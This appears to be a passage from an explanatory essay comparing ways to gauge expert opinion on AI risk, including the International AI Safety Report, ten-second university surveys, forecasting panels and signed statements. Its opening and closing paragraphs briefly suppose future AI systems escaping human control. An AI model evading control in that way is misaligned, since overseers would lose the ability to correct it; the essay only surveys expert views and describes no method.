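Governments have also asked experts to assess the evidence together. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, involves more than 100 specialists and has the backing of about thirty countries. Its first edition, in January 2025, reported broad agreement that AI at the time could not escape human control. Experts disagreed about whether later systems might do so within several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest probability but deserved attention because it would be so severe. The second edition, in February 2026, again reported widely differing views about how likely a loss of control was, and noted that AI had improved at some of the relevant skills.

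The assessment explains why experts disagree, which a median cannot do. But it does not count how many experts hold each opinion, so a view held by 2% of specialists can get as much space as one held by 60%. Its authors also had to agree on a text that dozens of governments would take seriously, which may have made the wording more cautious. Hansen and Brysse described similar pressures in climate science.

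### Ten-second surveys

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, and a large group of colleagues have tested a quicker way to measure scientific opinion, which is to ask scientists directly. A coordinator at each university emails the scientists there a link to one statement, and they choose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This takes about ten seconds. With counts of abstracts, such as those of Oreskes and Cook, observers have to guess what an author thinks when the abstract takes no position.

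In the first trial, in June 2023, coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries asked 20,085 scientists whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. They received 6,807 replies, a response rate of 34%, which is more than twice that of AI Impacts, without paying respondents. It probably helped that the form was short and that the invitation came from a colleague rather than a stranger.

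The statement about COVID-19 was an easy test because the evidence was overwhelming. In 2024 Vickers and several colleagues asked astrobiologists a harder question, whether life probably exists beyond Earth. Of the 521 who replied, 86.6% agreed that it does and fewer than 2% disagreed. No journal had reported a confirmed discovery of such life, so anyone who looked for such a report to judge what astrobiologists believed would have been badly wrong. The astrobiologists' agreement does not show that they are right. They were relying on general reasoning about the number of planets and the chemistry of life, much as people who worry about AI rely on general reasoning about goals and power.

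The method would need some changes for AI risk. People could interpret "AI is an existential risk" in many ways, so their agreement would reveal little. A better statement would include a probability and a date, such as "There is at least a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100." Coordinators at universities would also miss the many leading researchers who work for companies. But the same email could go to computer scientists, economists and biologists on the same day, which isn't possible with a survey of AI authors.

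### Which instrument to trust

A standing forecasting panel is the most useful of these methods for a speculative risk that crosses several disciplines. It can include experts from every relevant field, define the harm precisely, ask about the danger separately from the speed of progress, and record changes in opinion within months. However, its organizers choose the members, so the panel's median forecast may not match the median of any profession.

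A large survey with a neutral invitation, like AI Impacts', is a better guide to how common a belief is within one field, provided that it uses several question wordings and readers treat the numbers as rough. Ten-second surveys could be even better because their response rates are higher, but someone would first have to adapt them to collect probability estimates and include company researchers. The International AI Safety Report is a worse measure of opinion than all of these, though it is the best starting point for understanding the disagreement. An open question about people's greatest worry is even less useful for measuring opinion, since it measures only priorities.

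Signed statements are the weakest evidence of what experts in general believe, though they are good evidence that a view has respectable supporters. *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 1,171 signatories, refutes the claim that nobody building advanced AI fears losing control of it, but it doesn't show whether most of the signatories' colleagues agree.
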